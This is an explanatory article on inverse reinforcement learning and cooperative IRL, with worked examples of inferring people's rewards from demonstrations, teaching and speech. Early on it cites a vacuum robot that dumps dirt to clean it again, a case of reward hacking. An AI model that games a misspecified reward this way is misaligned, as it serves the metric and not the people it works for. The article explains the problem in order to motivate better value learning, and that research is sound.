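# Interactive value learning: how an AI can learn a reward function from people's explanations and answers

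## What is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. A program records a person's behaviour, assumes that it serves some goal fairly well, and computes a numerical description of that goal, which a robot or other AI system can then pursue on the person's behalf. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Economists had been using a very similar approach, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. A team used 110 million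 trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

For a robot that helps in a kitchen, the *state* at any moment includes where the robot stands, which cups are clean and whether the person is up yet. The robot has a set of *actions*, such as moving to the counter or pressing a button on the drinks machine, and each action leads to a new state with some probability (the machine sometimes jams). A *reward function*, usually written R, gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the person. The states, actions, probabilities and reward function make up a Markov decision process, provided that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for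 several actions, in every state.

The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a coffee worth 1 counts for 0.81 if it arrives two steps from now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy with a high value.

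Someone still has to write R, and hand-written reward functions easily go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt, so the best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The designer can reward a clean floor instead, but then the robot needs a number for how much a clean floor counts against a broken vase or a woken baby. People are bad at supplying such numbers, even for things they do every day. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which requires balancing following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and more. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently specify a reward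 function for "driving well". They report that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds behaviour that maximises a given reward function. Ng and Russell start with a Markov decision process whose reward function R is missing and a policy that is optimal for R, and the task is to find R. Sometimes the whole policy is available, but more realistically the agent (the robot or AI that is learning) has only a set of *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the person's behaviour. Standard IRL also assumes that the person is pursuing the reward itself rather than trying to teach the agent, which is known as the expert-demonstration assumption.

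The first step is to characterise every reward function that would make the observed policy optimal. Write a₁ for whatever action the person takes in each state. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander gives the condition, which must hold for every alternative action a:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R is now a list with one reward per state, I is the identity matrix, and each P is a table of the transition probabilities for one action. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the person carries on as observed. The first bracket compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. The condition therefore means that switching to another action would not lead somewhere better in any state.

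Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore prefer reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin and, among those, ones that put reward on only a few states. Both preferences are reasonable, but they are heuristics, and the person's behaviour is not evidence for them.

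A real kitchen has far too many states for each to have its own number. Abbeel and Ng deal with this through *features*, measurable aspects of a situation that a reward function can weigh. For the kitchen robot these might be how full the cup is, how much noise the robot makes and how close it stands to the person. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

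Each φ is a feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the robot must learn the weights w. Because the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. A robot whose totals match the person's therefore earns the same expected reward as the person, whatever the weights are. If the two sets of totals are at most a distance ε apart, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the robot's value is at most ε below the person's.

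Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the person's totals score higher than that policy's by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and looks for new weights under which the person's totals score higher than those of every policy so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the person a margin above ε.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated car, which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, but they could judge this only qualitatively because there was no true reward function to score against, and they picked each final policy by inspection. The learned weights mostly make sense. Collisions got −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the one that aimed at other cars. But collisions also got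 a very small positive weight (+0.009) for a third style, which kept to the middle lane and ignored other traffic. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers the policy's performance and not the weights. That may be enough for a robot that will repeat the same task in the same surroundings.

### Beliefs about rewards

Instead of settling on one reward function, an agent can keep many in play and attach a probability to each. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took this route. The probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have is the agent's *belief*. To update it, the agent needs to know how probable the observed action would be under each candidate. If the model allowed only perfect choices, a single slip by the person could rule out the true reward function for good. So they assume that good actions are merely more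 probable than bad ones:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s, b, R))

Q\*(s, a, R) is the discounted reward, under R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b open to the person. The number α expresses confidence in the person's ability to choose well: at α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows mistakes become rare. A person who chooses in this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, after a distribution in statistical physics with the same form. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

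P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The probabilities multiply because, in the model, the person follows one fixed policy, so each choice depends only on the current state.

A small case shows the arithmetic. The kitchen robot considers two possibilities. Either the person is a coffee lover, for whom coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, or a tea lover, for whom the values are reversed. The robot starts with an even belief, 0.50 each, and α is 1. Nothing else follows from the choice of drink, so Q\* is just the reward of the drink. A coffee lover then picks coffee with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and a tea lover picks it with probability 1/(e + 1), or about 0.27. The person picks coffee. The belief in "coffee lover" becomes

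(0.50 × 0.73) / (0.50 × 0.73 + 0.50 × 0.27) = 0.73

and after a second coffee it is 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or about 0.88. A tea on the third morning would take it back down to 0.73. All of this depends on α. At α = 5 one coffee is enough to move the belief to 0.99, which is too confident if the person in fact chooses carelessly.

*Regret* is the reward lost by acting on what was learned instead of on the true reward function. The robot's regret is 0 if it serves coffee to a coffee lover and 1 if it serves coffee to a tea lover. If the robot is still uncertain which drink the person prefers, averaging the regret over its belief gives its expected regret.

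| Coffees observed | Belief in "coffee lover" | Expected regret per cup of coffee served |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Ramachandran and Amir, who call regret "policy loss", prove that an agent minimises its expected regret by following the best policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, with each weighted by how probable the agent believes it is. After one coffee, the average reward is 0.73 for coffee and 0.27 for tea, so the robot should serve coffee. The theorem applies to a fixed belief, so it does not cover an agent that could still learn more before acting.

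They compared their method with the earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates came closer to the true rewards, and the resulting policies had lower regret. These demonstrators were programs, but there is also some evidence from people. Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted a closely related model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths held back for testing.

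The randomness in the formula has two interpretations. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error, so a coffee lover who takes tea has made a mistake. In the economists' version, the person chooses correctly, and the choice only looks random because the observer cannot see everything that matters to the person, such as a sore throat that makes tea the better drink that day. The choice probabilities can have the same form under either interpretation.

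### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Observing more mornings settles the question in the coffee example, but often no number of observations is enough. Suppose the drinks machine has two buttons, the left for coffee and the right for tea, and the person nearly always presses the left one. Reward function A gives 1 for getting coffee, and reward function B gives 1 for pressing the left button. On this machine, a left press earns 1 and a right press earns 0 under both functions, so each choice has the same probability under A as under B. An AI that starts out considering A and B equally likely will therefore still consider them equally likely after observing a thousand mornings.

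Then someone installs a new machine with the buttons swapped. Under A the robot should now press the right button, and under B it should press the left one and serve tea. Its expected regret is 0.50 whichever button it presses, the same as if it had never watched the person. A sensible designer would give A a much higher probability from the start, or leave buttons out of the list of features. Either would probably solve the problem here, but the knowledge would come from the designer, not the demonstrations.

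*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, calls IRL "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour if and only if a combination of two changes turns one into the other. The first change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same, which is how A and B differ. The second, potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. For example, the robot might receive points on entering the kitchen and give them back on leaving, so this favours no route over another.

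Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward is defined as the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses each action in each state. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally not the person's reward function. An agent that optimises it will do well as long as its surroundings stay the same, but can fail when they change. The same survey describes an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, in which one method learned a reward that depended on the details of how the original body moved. When the experimenters disabled two of the legs, the robot using that reward failed completely. With a second method, designed to separate the reward from the shaping terms, the robot developed a crawling gait.

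*Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, estimates the whole set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations. This describes the evidence more accurately than picking one function, but it postpones the choice among them, and a robot facing the new drinks machine still has to press a button. Other work adds evidence from a second environment. According to a 2021 result that Rawat and Rust cite, observing the same person in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways determines the reward function up to a constant. In the kitchen, the robot would watch the person use the new machine. With α = 1, seeing them press the right-hand button once would raise its belief in A from 0.50 to 0.73.

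## Why does standard inverse reinforcement learning leave no room for explaining or asking?

Someone standing beside the new drinks machine could settle the question of the two buttons with one sentence telling the robot to press whichever one makes coffee. The robot could also ask. Standard IRL allows neither, which was one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main criticisms of it. In their example, a person wants to teach a robot to get coffee. Making a cup efficiently while the robot watches would teach it poorly. A sensible teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and warn the robot about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and practise under guidance even if the first few cups were undrinkable.

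Each of these conflicts with a different part of the framework. An explanation consists of words, but the formula that updates the robot's belief covers only physical actions. Opening a cupboard to show what is inside is a physical action, but the robot can interpret it only as something the person wanted to do anyway. A question would have to come from the robot, which only watches during the demonstrations. The question about the steam button also concerns what an action does, whereas in the standard problem only the reward function is unknown. A further limit, which the coffee example does not show, is that behaviour reveals only the wishes a person is able to fulfil.

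### Behaviour as a message

Under the expert-demonstration assumption, the person never acts in order to teach. Boltzmann-rational choice does not relax this, because it allows the person to make mistakes, but they would make the same mistakes if they were alone in the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore class Ramachandran and Amir's method as a variation on the assumption. The assumption is a fair description of the travellers in Google Maps, since few people choose a route in order to teach a map. It is much less plausible for someone who knows that the robot is watching and will have to make the coffee tomorrow.

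People behave differently when they teach. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the routes that 58 people took across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, and everyone knew which. Half of the participants simply did the task. The other half also knew that a second person would watch their route and then have to cross a different grid. The first group took efficient routes. The second group wandered over several safe colours and looped back, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.

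A robot that assumes expert demonstrations will look for a reward that explains such detours. Suppose the person goes out of their way to open a cupboard they do not need, so that the robot can see the spare coffee. The detour costs them 2 in time and effort. The robot compares two reward functions. Under the true one, opening the cupboard is worth nothing in itself. Under the rival, it is worth 2, which exactly makes up for the cost, and the robot gives this odd idea a prior probability of 0.10. With α = 1, the probability that the person chooses the detour over the direct route is

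true reward function: e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1) = 0.119

rival: 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

After one showing, the belief in the rival becomes

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.119) = 0.32

and every further showing multiplies the odds by about 4.2. Suppose also that the robot's time is cheaper than the person's, so that opening the cupboard costs only 1 when the robot does it.

| Times the person has shown the cupboard | Belief that opening it is worth 2 | Net reward the robot expects from opening it |
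|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.66 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 0.89 | +0.78 |

After two demonstrations, the robot starts opening the cupboard every morning for no reason, and a third demonstration makes the problem worse. Assuming that the person is more competent also makes it worse. At α = 5, a single demonstration raises the probability of the rival reward function from 0.10 to above 0.99, because a careful person would almost never make a pointless detour. The robot can't represent the actual lesson, that the spare coffee is in the cupboard, because its beliefs are only about reward functions.

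Standard IRL can avoid this kind of misreading. When Ho and colleagues fed their participants' routes to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. Two details of the experiment probably helped. Looping over safe tiles lost no points, so the algorithm did not have to infer a hidden reward that made up for a loss. The experimenters had also constrained the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive weight, which ruled out the equivalent of the cupboard hypothesis in advance. Where a designer can safely impose such a constraint, teaching helps even a robot that cannot recognise it as teaching.

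Human observers often recognise when a demonstration is meant to teach. A parent teaching a child to tie shoelaces may fold the laces into "bunny ears". In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) point out that an observer who didn't realise the parent was teaching could explain the ears only as part of the task. They showed the recorded grid routes to new participants and told some of them that the person was trying to show which colours were safe. Being told this raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 14 per cent. Seeing a route from someone who really had been trying to show the safe colours raised the odds more, by about 50 per cent.

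Even infants seem to be sensitive to whether an adult is showing them something or just acting. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, discuss an experiment in which an adult switched on a lamp with their head. When the adult first caught the infant's attention, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands were free than if the adult was holding a blanket. When the adult did not address the infant, the experiment found no such difference.

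Ho and colleagues also model an observer who is unsure whether an action is a message, and the same idea would help the kitchen robot. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the person is teaching, and expects a teacher to open the cupboard nine times in ten under either reward function. One demonstration then raises the probability of the rival reward function only from 0.10 to 0.13. But someone has to give the robot this model of how teachers act, and the expert-demonstration assumption rules it out.

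### Watching without asking

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person who demonstrates concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps they do not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop. Perhaps they mind very much but could not attend to everything at once. The model in the paper makes the ambiguity exact. It gives each feature a level of care β as well as a weight w, so that the probability of a path τ is

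P(τ) ∝ exp( β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … + β_kw_kφ_k(τ) )

where each φ(τ) is the total of one feature along the path. Every weight appears only as a product with its β. If β is zero for the distance to the laptop, every path has the same probability whatever the weight is, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help. According to Merker and colleagues, current methods treat inconsistent behaviour as evidence that the person does not care, which in this case endangers the laptop.

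Their robot instead asks about features that vary more across the demonstrations than they should if the person had been attending to them. For example, it tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. In their tests, this recovered the reward better than asking random questions or passively watching more demonstrations. The person still answers with demonstrations rather than words.

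A learner can also investigate without words, by choosing the environments in which it observes the person. The kitchen robot learned something from the new drinks machine only because somebody happened to install it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner make such changes itself. If it can make actions lead wherever it likes, it can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. For the kitchen robot, this would mean rewiring the machine overnight and watching what the person does at breakfast. Few households would accept this, and the paper also considers a more realistic version in which the learner picks from a fixed set of environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has the learner choose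 environments, for cases in which it cannot question the expert directly. These methods give the agent an active role, but the person is still the subject of an experiment and has no way to volunteer information.

### Wishes the person cannot fulfil

Suppose a person gets the chance to play chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with the loser paying the winner $100. The person refuses because they would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov is watching, but it can't tell from the refusal whether to play on the person's behalf. The person may have been afraid of losing, but they may also not want more money or may dislike something about chess.

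The Bayesian formula can make this worse. It assumes that the person would play optimally after accepting the game, so refusing becomes strong evidence that they do not want the $100. A designer can fix this by building the person's real chance of winning into the model. But refusing is then the obvious choice both for someone who wants the money and for someone who hates chess, so the AI learns almost nothing about which of them it is observing. This is a serious limit because people have the most to gain from AI on tasks they cannot do themselves, and they have no good behaviour to show on those tasks.

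Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They take several imperfect demonstrators who share the same true reward function, each with a declared limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. For each demonstrator, they find every reward function under which the shortfall is within the limit, and then they keep only the reward functions that meet this condition for all the demonstrators. They prove that this can recover the right set of reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators behave differently enough from one another and the declared limits do not exclude the true reward function.

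In the chess case, one refusal is not enough, because refusing is optimal for someone who dislikes chess. If a stronger player with the same preferences and a small ε accepted the game, that would rule this explanation out. The guarantee is impressive, but it depends on values of ε that can't be learned from behaviour alone and have to come from someone who already knows roughly how well each demonstrator is doing.

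Judging a result is often far easier than producing it. The person cannot beat Kasparov, but they know whether they are pleased to have $100. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP, the problems for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution, and most believe NP is larger. Demonstrating good behaviour is like solving the problem, and evaluating someone else's behaviour is like checking the solution. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses this comparison to support training agents on people's evaluations.

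The comparison is only an analogy, and the size of the gap depends on the task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives the example of a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Calculating the hash may be no harder than checking it, while working back from the hash to the data may be much harder. In the kitchen, the person can taste whether the coffee is good but not whether there is lead in the water. Even where checking is easier, the agent has to show the person something and get a reaction. In some proposed protocols, for instance, the agent offers advice and sees whether the person takes it.

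### Is speech just another action?

IRL learns from actions, and speaking is an action, so perhaps learning from speech needs no new framework. The designer could add "say 'I like coffee'" to the person's possible actions. The likelihood in Bayesian IRL, which *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses, would then gain a factor for each sentence the person says.

The Boltzmann formula computes an action's probability from its reward, but it is unclear what reward to assign to saying "I like coffee." If talking carries no penalty and changes nothing in the kitchen, a coffee lover and a tea lover get the same reward for saying it. The formula then gives the sentence the same probability for both, so the robot's belief stays at 0.50 and it learns less from being told what the person wants than from watching them press a button once.

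Words do change things, as a defender of the objection can reply, because the robot hears them and brings coffee, and this is a large part of why people speak. But the model must then include the robot's reaction, which depends on how the robot interprets the words, and that interpretation is what the designer was trying to derive. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) avoids this circularity by modeling the speaker explicitly. The speaker chooses words that would lead a listener to act correctly, or that describe the underlying reward, and the robot infers the reward function from the words. If such a model implies that coffee lovers say "I like coffee" nineteen times in twenty and tea lovers once in twenty, hearing the sentence once raises the robot's belief that the person prefers coffee from 0.50 to 0.95. One observed coffee raised it only to 0.73. Speech can therefore enter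 the calculation as an observed action, as the objection claims, and reward-rational choice extends the same treatment to many kinds of feedback. But this approach still needs a theory of why people say what they say, which a list of possible sentences does not provide.

That theory must cover many kinds of statement. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) notes that people express their wishes through commands, counterfactuals, encouragement and stated preferences, among other forms. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions from descriptions. With the drinks machine, the instruction "Press the left button" gets the person coffee today but tea once the buttons have swapped places, whereas the description "I like coffee" remains useful on any machine. The theory must also allow for what each side can perceive, since "It's behind the blue tin" is little use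 to a robot whose camera cannot see colour. *Show or Tell?* reports an experiment in which differences in perception between teacher and learner hurt teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were worse at conveying nuance.

Even with a good model of speech, the robot would have to wait for the person to say the right thing. The person does not know what the robot is unsure about, and someone who has never thought about the laptop will not mention it. The robot therefore needs to be able to ask questions, for example by pointing to the steam button and asking what it does. It also needs to predict how the person might reply and judge whether the reply is worth the interruption. Standard IRL has no place for this decision because the robot starts acting only after it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made room for it by proposing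 a cooperative game in which the person and the robot both act and both receive the person's reward.

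## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning make teaching part of the problem?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named their game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The person, H, knows the shared reward function, but the robot, R, does not. CIRL is the simplest and best-known *assistance game*. This wider class also includes, for example, games in which the person is still finding out what they like. A CIRL game has the following parts.

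| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | Where the robot stands, which cups are clean |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Pressing a button, opening a cupboard |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | The machine sometimes jams |
| Θ | The possible values of a parameter θ, which only the person sees | Coffee lover or tea lover |
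| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 for the right drink, 0 for the wrong one |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and of θ, which both players know | An even chance of each taste |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

Chance first draws a state and a value of θ from P₀. At every step both players see the state, each chooses an action, and each sees what the other did. The robot's evidence about θ consists of these states and actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, and the best pair maximises

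V = E[ R(s₀, aᴴ₀, aᴿ₀; θ) + γR(s₁, aᴴ₁, aᴿ₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, aᴴ₂, aᴿ₂; θ) + … ]

This also removes an oddity of standard IRL. A robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers the reward function and adopts it as its own will try to drink coffee itself. In CIRL the robot aims to earn reward for the person, so once it has learned the routine, it has coffee ready when the person comes down.

### Why the players teach and learn

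The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning, but both still help the person and the robot earn more reward. If the person leaves the robot confused, it will make wrong drinks later, and each one lowers the person's total. The robot loses exactly as much, so it has a reason to find out what the person likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is itself the objective. In CIRL, teaching is worthwhile only when it increases the total reward, so a person whose robot is leaving tomorrow does better to make the coffee than to teach.

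This works only if both players can choose how to act. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had an assistant that did not know the person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits. The person in that model therefore could not choose to teach, even though the assistant had good reason to learn.

The game covers only part of the coffee lesson that motivated it. Only θ is hidden from the robot, so the person can teach it what they want, but not where the spare coffee is or what the steam button does. If the designer wants the robot to learn such facts, they have to be hidden too, which makes the game harder to solve.

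### Paperclips and staples

To compare CIRL with standard IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game in two. In the learning phase the person and the robot take turns, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. Their example has one action in each phase. The person makes two items: two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. Then the robot makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. For p paperclips and q staples the reward is

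θp + (1 − θ)q

where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely.

Suppose that θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert, as standard IRL defines one, takes the most reward available now and makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot expects an expert, so it concludes that θ is below 0.5, and the average of those values is 0.25. Since the robot will learn nothing more, it should act on that average, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. To the person, these are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9.

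Now suppose the person makes one of each, which together are worth 1.00. An expert would do this only at θ = 0.5, so the robot infers that value and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.10 on the robot's.

For which values of θ does this pay? Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ). Starting with one of each leads to 51 of both, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore at least as good as two staples when

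51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), that is, θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446

and at least as good as two paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, that is, θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554

| θ | Two staples | Robot's 90 staples | Total | Total after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 63.0 | 64.40 | 51 |
| 0.44 | 1.12 | 50.4 | 51.52 | 51 |
| 0.45 | 1.10 | 49.5 | 50.60 | 51 |
| 0.49 | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 | 51 |

The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), whereas an expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Knowing this gives the robot no reason to change its response. After seeing one of each, it would believe that θ is somewhere in that range, which still averages 0.5, so making 50 of each (worth 50) still beats making 90 of either (worth 45 on average).

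Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that expert demonstration is not always the person's best reply, even to a robot that expects it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert-demonstration assumption. However, the example is weak evidence of how much teaching improves on expert demonstration. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's total is 69.00 and the teacher's is 69.27, because most people in this game like one item well enough that the obvious choice is also the informative one.

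### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

The gain was much larger in a navigation experiment. In the first half of the game, the person steers across a grid while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each peaking at one point on the map and fading with distance. Both players know where the peaks are, but only the person knows the weights, which are drawn at random from between −1 and 1. A program played the person, so the experiment measures what good teaching could achieve but doesn't test whether people teach this way.

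The robot ran a standard IRL algorithm, which tries to match the feature totals it has observed. A useful demonstration therefore has totals close to those that a robot with the true weights would collect. The instructive program chose the path τ that maximised

w · φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖²

Here w · φ(τ) is the reward along the path τ, φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, and φ_w lists the totals expected from someone acting on the true weights w. η sets how much reward to give up for clarity, and η = 0 gives the expert's path. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward.

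Each type of demonstrator faced the same 500 sampled reward functions at each number of features. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the averages, and lower is better for all of them.

| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
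| Divergence between the behaviour that the inferred and true rewards predict | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between the inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures. With 10 features, they cut regret by almost three quarters but hardly improved the robot's estimate of the rewards, so the robot learned how to act on this map without learning much about the reward values.

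A follow-up experiment varied how careful the robot expected its teacher to be, using a parameter λ that plays the same role as α in the Boltzmann formula. Regret was lowest at a moderate λ. A robot that expects random behaviour (λ = 0) learns nothing from any path. At very high λ, the robot expects only the single best path, and many different reward functions share the same best path, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is right. A robot that allows for some noise can learn from the imperfect paths that a teacher chooses for clarity.

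Hadfield-Menell examines the teacher's carefulness in a separate model, where the person labels each situation with the action they prefer. A careless person's labels carry little information, so the robot learns slowly, but in the long run it can choose much better than the person does. The robot learns faster from a careful person but has less room to improve on their choices. Careful labelling also takes effort, which the person has to weigh against the value of a better-informed robot.

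### What the solution costs to compute

When two players plan together but see different things, each may have to track what the other might have seen and what the other thinks the first player has seen. Known algorithms for the general problem take time that is doubly exponential in its size. CIRL avoids the worst of this complexity because the person's only private information is θ, which they learn at the start.

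The game can be turned into a problem with a single decision-maker by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "press left if you love coffee and right if you love tea", which the person applies to their own θ. Any pair of policies for the original game corresponds to some set of instructions from the coordinator, and the players can carry out any such instructions themselves, so solving the coordinator's problem also solves the original game. Because θ is hidden from the coordinator, this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and it has only |S| × |Θ| underlying states.

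In a POMDP, the best decision depends on the past only through the current belief, because the belief contains all the information from the past about the hidden part of the state. The coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the robot's, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief, and the person uses those and θ. In the coffee example, the robot reached a belief of 0.73 both after one coffee and after two coffees and a tea, so it can forget which of these happened.

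The coordinator still has a huge number of instructions to choose from, because a rule for the person specifies an action for every possible θ. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| possible instructions at every step. If each player has four actions, there are 64 instructions with two possible reward functions and 16,384 with six.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the planner can skip nearly all of them. Suppose that the robot has a plan σ: do aᴿ now, then follow the plan σ(aᴴ) once it has seen the person do aᴴ. The person knows θ, so they can work out exactly which of their actions is best against this plan. Its value is

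V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_aᴴ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

The maximum gives the person's best action for each θ, so the planner can skip rules that prescribe any other action. It then searches over only the |Aᴿ| robot actions, four in the example above, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. Replacing the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions lets the method handle a Boltzmann-rational person too.

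They tested it on a game in which a person and a robot cook together and only the person knows the recipe. These are the times with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

In one game, the person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. Malik and colleagues assume that a person who ignores the robot picks at random between meat and bread for a sandwich, or among all three ingredients for soup. If that person picks bread, the robot's belief that they want a sandwich rises only from 0.50 to 0.60. In the CIRL solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich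 does nothing. Doing nothing would make no sense for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person does not want soup, since they would otherwise have prepared tomatoes. In simulations with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always finished the right recipe, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

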